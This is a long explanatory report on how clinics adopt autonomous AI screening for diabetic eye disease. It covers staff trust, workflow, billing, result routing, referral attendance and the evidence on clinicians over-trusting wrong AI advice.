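The Danish staff generally trusted the results, and few people worried that AI produced them. One nurse called it "the future". But in 10 of the 12 practices, every patient was due to see an ophthalmologist whatever the software found. In the last two, the study planned no eye exam after a green result. Most of the staff therefore knew that a specialist would have a chance to catch any mistake, and one nurse who trusted the green results still found that reassuring. The staff's answers are weak evidence of how staff would feel if a green result meant no eye exam for a year.

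Staff also had little to base their trust on. They said they would accept the test if it was valid, but the interviews ended in December 2023 and the accuracy results did not come out until 2026. Three people hadn't thought much about whether the results were right, because they knew the screening was part of a study. Patients could tell staff whether a result matched their last eye exam, but that is a poor check because about 82% of Danes with type 2 diabetes have no retinopathy.

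One nurse said that when a machine interprets a heart tracing, staff always have their own interpretation as well, but they could not do this with a picture of the retina. A few of her colleagues concluded that they would have no choice but to trust the screening if it became routine.

### Who is due for a test, and who pays for it?

Staff have to find the patients who need screening, preferably before they arrive. In Australia, about half of the people who declined the test and gave a reason had recently had an eye exam, so staff spent time inviting people who didn't need the test. Two of the US health centres had central teams that searched for eligible patients and phoned them in advance. Staff at another went through the day's appointments at a morning meeting, and at the smallest, the medical assistant or nurse who took vital signs identified eligible patients.

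At UI Health, a Chicago hospital system that uses EyeArt, an alert appears when a medical assistant shows a patient who is overdue for an eye exam to a room, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *The Illinois Eye and Ear/UIC Health Experience*. The assistant checks that the patient hasn't had an eye exam elsewhere in the past year, then prepares the order for the clinician. The alert only identifies patients who are due, so someone still needs to ask about symptoms and earlier eye treatment to check that the test suits them.

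The Danish staff worried about who would buy the camera and what the practice would earn from using it. Two said that some of the money should go to the person doing the screening. In Chicago, the ophthalmology department bought the cameras and the primary care department bills for the tests, but an independent practice has no eye department to share the cost.

Low insurance payments can end a screening programme. *Barriers to Implementation of Teleretinal Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Programs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of five University of California campuses where specialists read the images. One campus had closed its programme in 2015 because insurers paid too little. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, now pays for autonomous AI exams too, but a clinic still needs enough patients to cover the cost of the camera.

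The clinic also may not receive the savings. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, August 2026) reported that AI screening cut the cost of each diagnosed case by about 52% compared with referral by a physician. Most of the savings came from lower indirect costs for patients and their carers, which is a good reason for a health system to pay for screening but doesn't help a practice manager balance the budget.

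### When should the clinic do the test?

Most of the Danish staff wanted to include the test in the annual diabetes consultation. That way, the patient makes one trip, and the nurse can discuss the result along with everything else. Two people worried that this would be too much for the patient to take in, though they still wanted the test to be part of an existing visit. Combining the appointments also creates competition for the camera. In one practice, three people held their diabetes consultations at the same time, so they would have needed to agree on who could use it when.

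The timing of the test within the visit can also cause problems. In Chicago, the medical assistant usually takes the photographs before the patient sees the clinician, so that the result is ready for the consultation. Any delay then holds up the clinician as well. If time is short, she takes them afterwards. In rural New York, where the test came after the appointment, some patients left without it because they hadn't known about it and had already arranged a lift home. Staff proposed making the photographs a standard part of the annual diabetes visit and telling patients when they book. Arya and colleagues have not yet tested this plan.

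Some Danish practices instead booked several screenings in a row, which one nurse found more efficient. Staff only have to darken the room and start the equipment once, and the operator gets several patients' practice in one session. However, patients may have to make a separate trip, and some won't come. The New York clinics also held 14 half-day sessions with a visiting optometrist, with room for 112 patients. They booked 89 and saw 52, so more than half the slots went unused. These were full eye exams of about 45 minutes, and an empty screening slot would waste less time if a medical assistant could do other work in the meantime. But a practice that books screenings in a row should expect gaps, and it loses some of the convenience that makes screening in primary care attractive.

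The third option is a dedicated operator, who keeps up her skills and doesn't have to leave another task to run the test. Goldstein and colleagues, who all worked for the manufacturer, found that having specific operators also helped when other staff left. A programme may have little choice but to hire operators. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy by Using Digital Fundus Photographs*, a study in Bangladesh without AI, staff turnover was so high that only one of the participating diabetes centres could spare its own nurses or paramedics, and the project had to hire people to take the photographs.

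The cost is a salary, and few clinics have enough patients to justify one. After a year, the four US health centres together performed 174 exams a month, an average of about two per centre each working day, though some may have done fewer. Two of the centres reached 95 and 79 exams a month after a senior clinician began to promote the test. These figures add up to exactly 174, so either they come from different months or the other two centres were doing no exams by then.

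An operator who does two exams a day also needs other work. Some of the US centres assigned the test to nurses who already coordinated diabetes care, and who could teach patients about diabetes or arrange blood tests in the same appointment. One Danish nurse doubted that the test needed a nurse and suggested a social and health care assistant, whose time costs less. Several small practices could also share an operator who travels between them with the camera, but each practice would then have to schedule its patients on the days the operator visits.

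A small practice can combine the first two approaches by holding its annual diabetes visits on the same few days and testing patients then. One of the Danish practices did something similar when it moved some check-ups earlier and scheduled several screenings in a row. With this arrangement, patients make only one trip, and the practice needs a dark room and one of its two trained operators only on those days. The extra work falls mainly on whoever manages the appointments.

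## How do results reach the patient record and the specialist?

The software's result has to get into the right patient's record, and anyone with a positive result or no result needs an appointment with a specialist. Either step can fail even when the photographs are good and the software reads them correctly.

### One exam through a connected record

The protocol for DRES-POCAI, the San Diego trial whose operators had two days' training, describes how Diaz and colleagues connected EyeArt to Epic, a widely used electronic record system. They did this at two clinics run by San Ysidro Health, a community provider whose patients often lack insurance or transport.

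An exam starts when the operator creates a screening order in the patient's record. Epic sends the order to EyeArt's server as an HL7 (Health Level 7) message, which follows a set of standards for exchanging orders, results and other data between medical computer systems. The operator then opens EyeArt's program on the clinic computer, picks the patient's order from the worklist and takes the photographs. The order includes the patient's identity, so the operator doesn't have to retype it.

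The server analyses the photographs and returns the result to Epic in a second HL7 message. The photographs go into the clinic's central image archive, where staff can look up a patient's scans. Such archives normally use DICOM, a standard file format that stores the patient's details with the image. Epic then generates the appropriate referral based on the result and prompts the patient's primary care doctor to review and approve it.

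| EyeArt result | Next step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| More-than-mild or sight-threatening retinopathy | Referral to a retina specialist | Processed within 24 hours |
| No result after three attempts | Referral to an ophthalmologist | Processed within 72 hours |
| Neither level of disease detected | Repeat screening | 12 months |

The first two deadlines cover processing the referral, not seeing the patient. A referral that leaves the clinic within a day does little good if the retina specialist has no free appointments for months. The protocol also sets the same deadline for all positive results, although EyeArt reports separately whether the disease threatens sight, so the specialist's office would have to read the report to decide whom to see first.

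Converting the result into a diagnosis code can also lose information. Diaz and colleagues match a negative result to codes for diabetes without complications and to codes for mild retinopathy, because EyeArt doesn't tell the two apart. If a record system automatically entered "without complications" after every negative result, some patients with mild retinopathy would appear to have healthy eyes.

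It isn't yet clear how well the San Diego arrangement works. Tundra Space's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists an enrolment of 548 people, compared with the 848 planned in the protocol, and a completion date of April 2026. The team does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

The smaller number may not matter much for the main outcome, the share of patients who complete screening, because patients in the AI group have the test at the visit when they join the trial. It will matter more for secondary outcomes such as new diagnoses of retinopathy. The trial also can't show how much the record connection contributes, since no group has AI screening without it. Research assistants run the exams, and navigators help patients in both groups book appointments, so an ordinary clinic will probably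 have more problems than the trial has.

### Moving the data by hand

Many small clinics won't have a connection like this. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on Epic, along with the cost of equipment, licences and trained staff, may prevent smaller health centres from using the approach. LumineticsCore sends results directly into the record only "where a health system is integrated", as Goldstein and colleagues put it.

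Neither paper describes what staff do otherwise, but the operator probably types the patient's name, date of birth and record number into the AI program. After the exam, she would save the report as a PDF and upload it to the patient's record. Someone would then have to write the referral, send it, and set a reminder for next year's test.

A doctor can read the result in the PDF, but most record systems can't use the file to generate a referral or list all patients with positive results. Staff have to re-enter the result in a searchable field to make that possible, which is easy to skip on a busy day.

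A practice with three exams a week can probably manage this way, and it may be cheaper than paying for a connection. Every Friday, one person could compare the exams listed in the AI program with the results in the record, which would take a few minutes and catch most missing reports. A clinic with 95 exams a month, like the busiest of the four US health centres that Goldstein and colleagues describe, has much more reason to pay for a connection.

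### Where results can get lost

Studies of AI screening rarely report clerical errors, so most of the failures below are inferences from how the systems work.

| Failure | How it could happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Result filed under the wrong patient | The operator mistypes a record number or picks the wrong order | Inferred |
| Result never filed | A message fails, or nobody uploads the PDF | Inferred for AI results. In rural New York, missed steps could keep photographs from reaching the remote specialist |
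| No-result exam recorded as a completed screen | The record system closes the order when any report arrives | Inferred |
| Referral never approved | The request sits in a doctor's inbox | Inferred |
| Specialist's findings never return | The eye clinic sends a scanned letter, or nothing | Partly documented in San Diego and in the ACCESS trial |

A connected record reduces typing errors, but the operator can still select the wrong patient from the worklist. The result then goes into that patient's record with no visible sign of the mistake. That patient may be referred unnecessarily, and the person who was actually tested may miss a referral they need. The usual safeguard is to ask patients for their name and date of birth before taking the first photograph and check the answer against the order on the screen.

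Exams that produce no result are easy to lose because the computer counts an exam as complete once the operator has taken photographs and the software has returned a report. If the report switches off the annual reminder, the patient will seem up to date for a year although nobody has assessed the retina. The San Diego protocol avoids this by making a missing result a reason for urgent referral. A clinic can test its own system before launch by running a fictitious patient through it with each possible result and checking what happens to the reminder.

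The doctor's approval is a useful check, because someone who knows the patient may notice that he already sees a retina specialist. But it also makes the referral depend on one person responding. Diaz and colleagues don't explain what happens if the doctor is on leave or misses the 24-hour deadline. The clinic could forward overdue requests to a named colleague, or send referrals automatically unless the doctor cancels them. Automatic referral would be low-risk for most patients because an unnecessary eye exam does little harm.

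There is better evidence that clinics struggle to find out what happened at the specialist's. Staff checking who was eligible for the San Diego trial had to read scanned reports from optometrists and ophthalmologists, so some eye reports existed only as scans even at clinics with a modern connection for AI results. In the ACCESS trial, a coordinator collected three phone numbers from every participant but couldn't reach three of the 82 people in the comparison group to ask whether they had had their eye exam. A clinic without research staff will probably lose track of more patients.

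Without the specialist's report, the clinic can't tell a patient who skipped the appointment from one who went and had healthy eyes. Staff also don't learn which of the AI's positive results were correct.

When a specialist also reviews the photographs, the patient record could end up with two conflicting results. At UI Health in Chicago, patients get the AI result the same day, and an eye specialist reviews the images within a week. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the diagnosis is based on the specialist's review, and the eye department contacts the patient and the primary care doctor if it finds anything more. Unless the specialist's result clearly replaces the AI result, a doctor who sees the patient six months later might act on the wrong one.

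### Clinics get paid for the test

US clinics bill for these exams under code 92229 in Current Procedural Terminology, the standard list of codes for medical services. The code covers photographs of one or both eyes with an automated analysis and report at the point of care. Medicare set a national value for it in the 2022 fee schedule. The fee is for the test, so a clinic earns the same under this code whether or not a patient with a positive result sees a specialist.

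Payment rules can also affect what ends up in the record. *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Land, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of insurance claims for retinal photographs from 2011 to 2021. Insurers paid a shrinking share of claims for remote imaging, especially under 92227, the code for screening people with diabetes who have no known eye disease. Payment under a less specific code, 92250, rose by comparison, which gave clinics an incentive to use the wrong code. Wrong codes make it harder to count how many patients have been screened.

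Quality targets also measure whether the test was done. HEDIS, a set of measures for comparing US health plans, includes the share of members with diabetes who have had an eye exam. Medicare's MIPS programme, which adjusts clinicians' payments based on performance, has a similar measure. Insurers and clinics call a missing exam a "care gap", and an AI exam can close it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* presents this as an advantage of the technology, since clinics have historically struggled to meet these targets.

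In the same trial, all 81 young people in the AI group completed the exam, so the group scored 100% on the measure, even though nine of the 25 with a positive result did not see an eye care provider in the next six months. If a positive exam only counted once the patient had attended follow-up, the score would be 72 out of 81, or 89%. That is still four times the comparison group's 22%, so the existing target is useful, but it gives clinics no reason to contact patients who miss follow-up.

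Exams that produce no result could distort the score more. In the Karlsburg comparison of operators, 36.5% of patients had no result. If a clinic with that failure rate recorded every attempt as a completed screen, it would report screening 100% of its patients when it had successfully screened only 63.5%.

Alongside the screening rate, clinics could track a figure such as the share of patients with a positive result or no result who had seen a specialist within three months. Raising that figure takes staff time, which the fee for the test may not cover. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) argue in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that health systems should budget for both the software and this work, including training staff to counsel patients and help with appointments.

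### Does an immediate result get patients to a specialist?

In three randomised trials, patients who got an AI result on the spot were more likely to see a specialist. The trials made different comparisons, though, and many patients still didn't go.

| Trial | Immediate AI result | Comparison | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, United States | Referral only after a positive result | Referral of everyone, without a test | 16 of 25 (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
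| RAIDERS, Rwanda | Positive result given at once | Referral advice after 3 to 5 days | 70 of 136 (51.5%) | 55 of 139 (39.6%) |
| Tanzania | Result and counselling in person | Result and counselling by phone, weeks later | 35.9% | 18.2% |

ACCESS took place at a diabetes centre in Baltimore with patients aged 8 to 21. The FDA has not cleared the software for people that young, so a retina specialist checked every photograph. The comparison group got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to arrange one. Only 18 of the 82 went. The AI group had the exam during the clinic visit, and all 81 got a result on whether they had disease. This is strong evidence that offering the exam during a clinic visit gets more people tested.

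The follow-through figures are harder to interpret because the 64% refers to people who had just heard that the software had found disease, while the 22% refers to everyone in the comparison group, most of whom had no particular reason to worry. The groups differed in who saw an eye care provider, but the number who did was about the same, 16 in the AI group and 18 in the comparison group.

Judged against the specialist's review, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 10 of the 25 positive results were correct. None of the 18 comparison patients who had an eye exam had diabetic eye disease. If the disease was as common in the comparison group as in the AI group, about 10 comparison patients had it, all among the 64 with no recorded exam. The AI therefore seems to have directed appointments towards the people who needed them. But the paper doesn't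 report whether any of the 10 AI-group patients with disease were among the nine who skipped follow-up.

The Rwandan trial is a better test of whether speed itself matters, because everyone in it had a positive AI result. Half learned this immediately, while the others got their referral advice after a person had graded the photographs. Leigh and colleagues report that immediate feedback raised attendance by about 12 percentage points. The trial counted visits within 30 days of each patient hearing about the referral, so both groups had the same amount of time to attend.

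However, the evidence for that difference is weak. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would have been about 0.06 if one fewer patient in the immediate group had attended. The true benefit could be much smaller or much larger than 12 points.

The Tanzanian trial was the largest of the three, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that attendance within eight weeks was almost twice as high with AI. The trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, defines the main outcome as attendance among people with "true referable" disease. This is more informative than counting everyone with a positive AI result, because false alarms can't inflate the figure.

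Patients who attended after AI screening did so an average of 10.9 days after the test, compared with 36.9 days in the other group, according to *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, a summary from ICEH, the school's eye health centre. Most of that 26-day difference probably comes from the wait for results, which typically took two to four weeks in the standard service. The wait may also explain some of the difference in attendance. If the eight weeks started on the day of screening, comparison patients had only four to six weeks left to attend after getting their result.

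ICEH suggests that talking to patients face to face may also have helped. Health workers in the AI group could counsel people at the screening site, whereas people in the comparison group were counselled by phone. The trial can't separate the effect of counselling in person from that of the AI. A clinic would get both together anyway, but installing the software without giving staff time to talk to patients might achieve less. Even with both, nearly two in three people with referable disease had not attended after eight weeks.

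Leigh and colleagues' review pooled six studies, including ACCESS and the Rwandan trial but not the later Tanzanian one. Referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend with AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low, because the results varied widely and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished. Some programmes also added reminders or phone calls, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI. The benefit was about one extra completed referral for every four patients referred. The reviewers describe it as one for every four patients screened, but their figures count only referred patients, and the benefit per person screened is much smaller.

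The review can't show whether patients without a result are as likely to attend as those with a positive one. Three of the studies counted the two groups together, two excluded patients without a result, and ACCESS had none. Hearing that the camera couldn't get a clear picture may worry people less than hearing that the software found disease.

### Booking before the patient leaves

An immediate result also lets staff book the follow-up appointment before the patient leaves. At UI Health, the medical assistant now schedules a full eye exam for each patient with a positive result, a task it used to leave to patients. The clinician receives the eye referral together with the order for the photographs and can sign both at once. UI Health planned to measure how many patients keep these appointments, but the Academy's account has no figures yet.

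The four US health centres in Goldstein and colleagues' review did the same. Three had no eye specialists, so they made referral arrangements with outside practices before the first exam. At least one employed a coordinator to make sure patients got there. Referral arrangements are worth making early, since an operator can't book an appointment if no eye clinic has agreed to take the patients.

A phone call after the test may be the next best option. In one US programme in Leigh and colleagues' review, staff called patients within two weeks of the AI test to schedule the exam. Attendance reached 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after a year. In an earlier group that received a routine referral without a test, only 18.7% attended. The programme introduced AI and the calls together, so their separate effects are unknown.

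The slow rise also shows why a clinic should keep its list of outstanding referrals open, since many patients who hadn't attended after three months went later. But three months may already be too long for someone with sight-threatening retinopathy, so the clinic should call those patients first.

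## Do staff accept wrong results?

Some AI results are wrong, which can lead to a wrong referral or 12-month recall. Researchers have a standard way to test whether people notice these errors, but it works best with users who could have done the task themselves.

### How researchers measure over-trust

Researchers show people cases with a known answer, make sure the AI gets some wrong, and record what people do. Each decision falls into one of four groups.

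| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-trust |
| AI is wrong | Over-trust | Appropriate reliance |

The over-trust rate is the share of the wrong answers people see that they go on to follow. Counting only how often people agree with the AI would be misleading. Someone who follows every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time makes the correct choice in 90% of cases, but her over-trust rate is 100%.

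Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-trust or under-trust from people's decisions. The participants were novices in 20 of them. The review separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with advice. It warns that asking people about their trust doesn't show whether they rely on the AI at the right times.

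The clearest sign of over-trust is when a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls a negative consultation. Agreeing with a wrong answer is a less clear sign, because the person might have made the same mistake alone.

Staff can accept a wrong result by acting on bad advice (a commission error) or by missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes omission errors among doctors who read mammograms with computer prompts. Some failed to act when the computer missed an abnormality. When a mammogram was ambiguous, some took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to call the patient back.

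In eye screening, referring someone after a false alarm resembles a commission error, and sending someone home after the test misses their disease resembles an omission error.

### Why this hardly applies to an operator

The four groups only make sense if the user has some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and an operator who can't read a retinal photograph has almost no way to do so. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software gave 906 right results and 94 wrong ones (88 false alarms and 6 missed cases). An operator who accepts all 1,000 results has an over-trust rate of 100% and an under-trust rate of zero.

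If she instead overrode one result in ten, on hunches unrelated to who has the disease, she would on average correct about 9 of the 94 errors, nearly all of them false alarms, and overturn about 91 correct results. About four people with referable disease would lose their referral, and she would have a less than even chance of catching any of the six missed cases. Her patients would be worse off even though her over-trust rate would fall to 90%.

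The number of wrong results depends on the software, the patients and the quality of the photographs. The staff member running the test can control only the quality of the photographs, and only partly.

### The mistakes an operator could avoid

Operators can avoid some over-trust because it involves things they can see or ask about.

| Mistake | What the operator could notice | What a study could count |
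|---|---|---|
| Submitting a poor image because the software will check it | Blur, darkness or an eyelid in the picture | Share of visibly poor images that operators submit without trying again |
| Testing someone outside the approved group | Earlier retinopathy, laser treatment or current symptoms | Share of ineligible patients whom operators test |
| Ignoring symptoms after a negative result | Floaters or blurred vision that the patient mentions | Share of patients with symptoms who leave without a referral |
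| Treating "no retinopathy" as "healthy eyes" | The limits stated in the instructions | Share of patients who hear that they need no other eye care |

In the last three cases, the software's result may be correct. A patient can have no referable retinopathy and still have floaters from a torn retina, which needs urgent attention. If the operator accepted the negative result, the standard measure would count that as appropriate reliance, because the AI was right about retinopathy. A study of operators would also have to count cases where staff use a correct result to answer a question the test doesn't cover.

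Staff can also make the third mistake months after the exam. A patient who had a negative result in March may phone in June about blurred vision, and the staff member who takes the call may decide that it can wait until next year's test. The staff member may never have used the camera, so a study that only observed exams would miss the error.

When staff submit poor images, it is harder to tell whether they trust the software too much. The Danish accuracy study showed that staff submitted many photographs that experts could not read, and that the software accepted all of them. The study could not show which of these the operators had looked at and considered good enough, which would reflect a lack of skill, and which they had never looked at because they expected the software to reject poor images, which would be over-trust. A lack of skill calls for a different kind of training than over-trust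 does.

### Has anyone measured this in operators?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often operators of an autonomous test accept a wrong result or make any of these mistakes because of the AI. The closest evidence comes from interviews in which Krogh and colleagues found that the Danish staff generally trusted the results, including green ones, though most knew that an ophthalmologist would also see their patients. Manufacturers' trials have not measured this either. In the IDx-DR trial, for instance, the operators never saw the results.

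Ultrasound research has a similar gap. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, found no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they were scanning. Research on other medical AI has mostly involved clinicians who can form their own opinion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, though the other 47 may not have looked for them.

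An experiment with operators would not be difficult. Actors could play patients with floaters or a history of laser treatment, and operators would decide whether each one needed to see an eye doctor. Half the operators would first see a negative AI result, while the others would see no result. If the first group sent fewer of these patients to a doctor, the difference would be the effect of the AI result.

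Without such a study, the nearest evidence comes from people who judged an image or a written case with an AI's help.

### Lay people and doctors judging skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, MIT and elsewhere, compared people with and without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

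Each person judged every photograph with and without AI, which was right on 10 photographs and wrong on two. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of AI output. One gave only an answer and a confidence level. The other three also included either a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model.

| AI output | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong |
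|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that the text gives non-experts a complete and plausible account, whereas they still have to interpret a heat map. The prompt may also have made the explanations sound overconfident.

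Wrong answers from the AI lowered people's accuracy more than right answers raised it. This is partly because people were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so they had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. The AI still raised overall accuracy to 75.8%, because it was right five times as often as it was wrong. With the plainest output, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were wrong about 37% of the time, assuming people followed it just as readily.

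The plainest output most resembles an eye-screening report, which gives a result with little or no explanation. Even without a persuasive explanation, wrong answers lowered lay people's accuracy by nearly 15 points.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. Each looked at photographs of 12 cases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each case. The AI was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average. Its correct answers helped the physicians considerably, and its wrong answers had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise to resist the AI's errors.

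However, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced an incorrect diagnosis with the AI's incorrect diagnosis would score the same as one who ignored the AI.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI was right. This comparison is fairer because both groups had the same task, but the label has a similar flaw. If the AI was wrong on two cases, a physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would still get both wrong about 78% of the time, so she could look deferential without having deferred. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore be a difference in knowledge.

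The study is good evidence that lay people follow wrong advice, but much weaker evidence that primary care physicians resist it.

### Specialists also follow wrong advice

Experts' errors are easier to see when the experts start from a high level of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

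| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost 37 percentage points. These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because the comparison is with correct suggestions, which may have raised the higher figures. No group worked without suggestions, so it is impossible to tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made alone.

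Rosbach and colleagues recorded experts' unaided answers in their 2026 pathology study. Twenty-eight trained experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with a real AI system, whose estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and often far from correct for the others. The experts had limited time for half of the images in each round.

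The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share would probably be higher among cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for one image in five, experts would have switched to a wrong answer in about a third of those cases. But some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. These estimates vary a lot, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI to show how often experts change their minds anyway.

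Time pressure made the errors from these switches larger, but did not make the switches more common. The experts also relied on the AI more when they were short of time. This could matter in a busy clinic, although an operator under pressure could take different shortcuts, such as skipping the questions about symptoms.

Overall, the AI improved the experts' accuracy. However, an AI can raise a group's average accuracy and still lead some members to make errors they would not have made alone.

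### Doctors trained in AI literacy

People who know that AI makes mistakes can still accept its wrong results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically.

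The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference material and read recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the others saw the unaltered versions. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in.

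| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the adjusted loss in reasoning scores would be about 28 points on the three with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

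The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of training did not eliminate automation bias in these doctors, which suggests that a short warning about it may not be enough.

### Would wrong advice from a colleague have the same effect?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Doctors might have made the same mistake if the flawed recommendation had come from a respected colleague or a textbook. If so, the trial revealed little about AI.

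The study's design supports their objection. Both groups received AI advice, so the researchers could compare wrong advice with right advice but not AI advice with human advice. To show that doctors defer more to machines than to people, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors attributed to a colleague.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run a similar experiment with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with the help of written advice, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but half of the doctors were told it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

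Inaccurate advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. About 42% of the internal and emergency doctors got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Some would have got them wrong without any advice, but the experiment did not measure how many.

This largely supports the objection. Doctors followed bad advice whether they thought it came from a person or a machine. The label may still have had a small effect, particularly among the internal and emergency medicine doctors, for whom the result was closer to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

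The label can matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up with the same materials, gave doctors only correct advice. They were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. This suggests they were more willing to follow AI advice, but they never saw the AI make a mistake.

It makes no difference to patients whether a doctor would have followed a colleague just as readily, but it matters for training. If people tend to accept any confident recommendation, a warning about AI addresses only part of the problem, and staff may need to practise checking advice in general. Software can also spread an error further than one colleague could, because a system that overlooks a certain type of lesion may overlook it in every clinic that uses it.

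Gaube and colleagues also found that the radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, yet followed it as often as advice from a human. Screening staff who tell an interviewer they are wary of the AI may still follow its recommendations.

### Doctors who failed to notice a classifier's errors

After seeing enough patients, staff might notice that a system's results don't match the outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) tested whether doctors would notice this.

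In two online experiments, doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

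| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

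In both experiments, the doctors followed the labels and ended up believing them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. They could have discovered the truth by comparing recovery with and without the drug in each group, but their own choices made this harder. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had almost nothing to compare the drug with.

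Their choices also made the AI's labels look correct. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, only because more patients in the first group got the drug. A doctor who remembered the recoveries but not which patients got the drug would conclude that the AI was right.

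Something similar can happen in a screening programme, where nobody looks for disease in patients with negative results. Those results can therefore seem reliable to staff even if the software misses more cases than it should.

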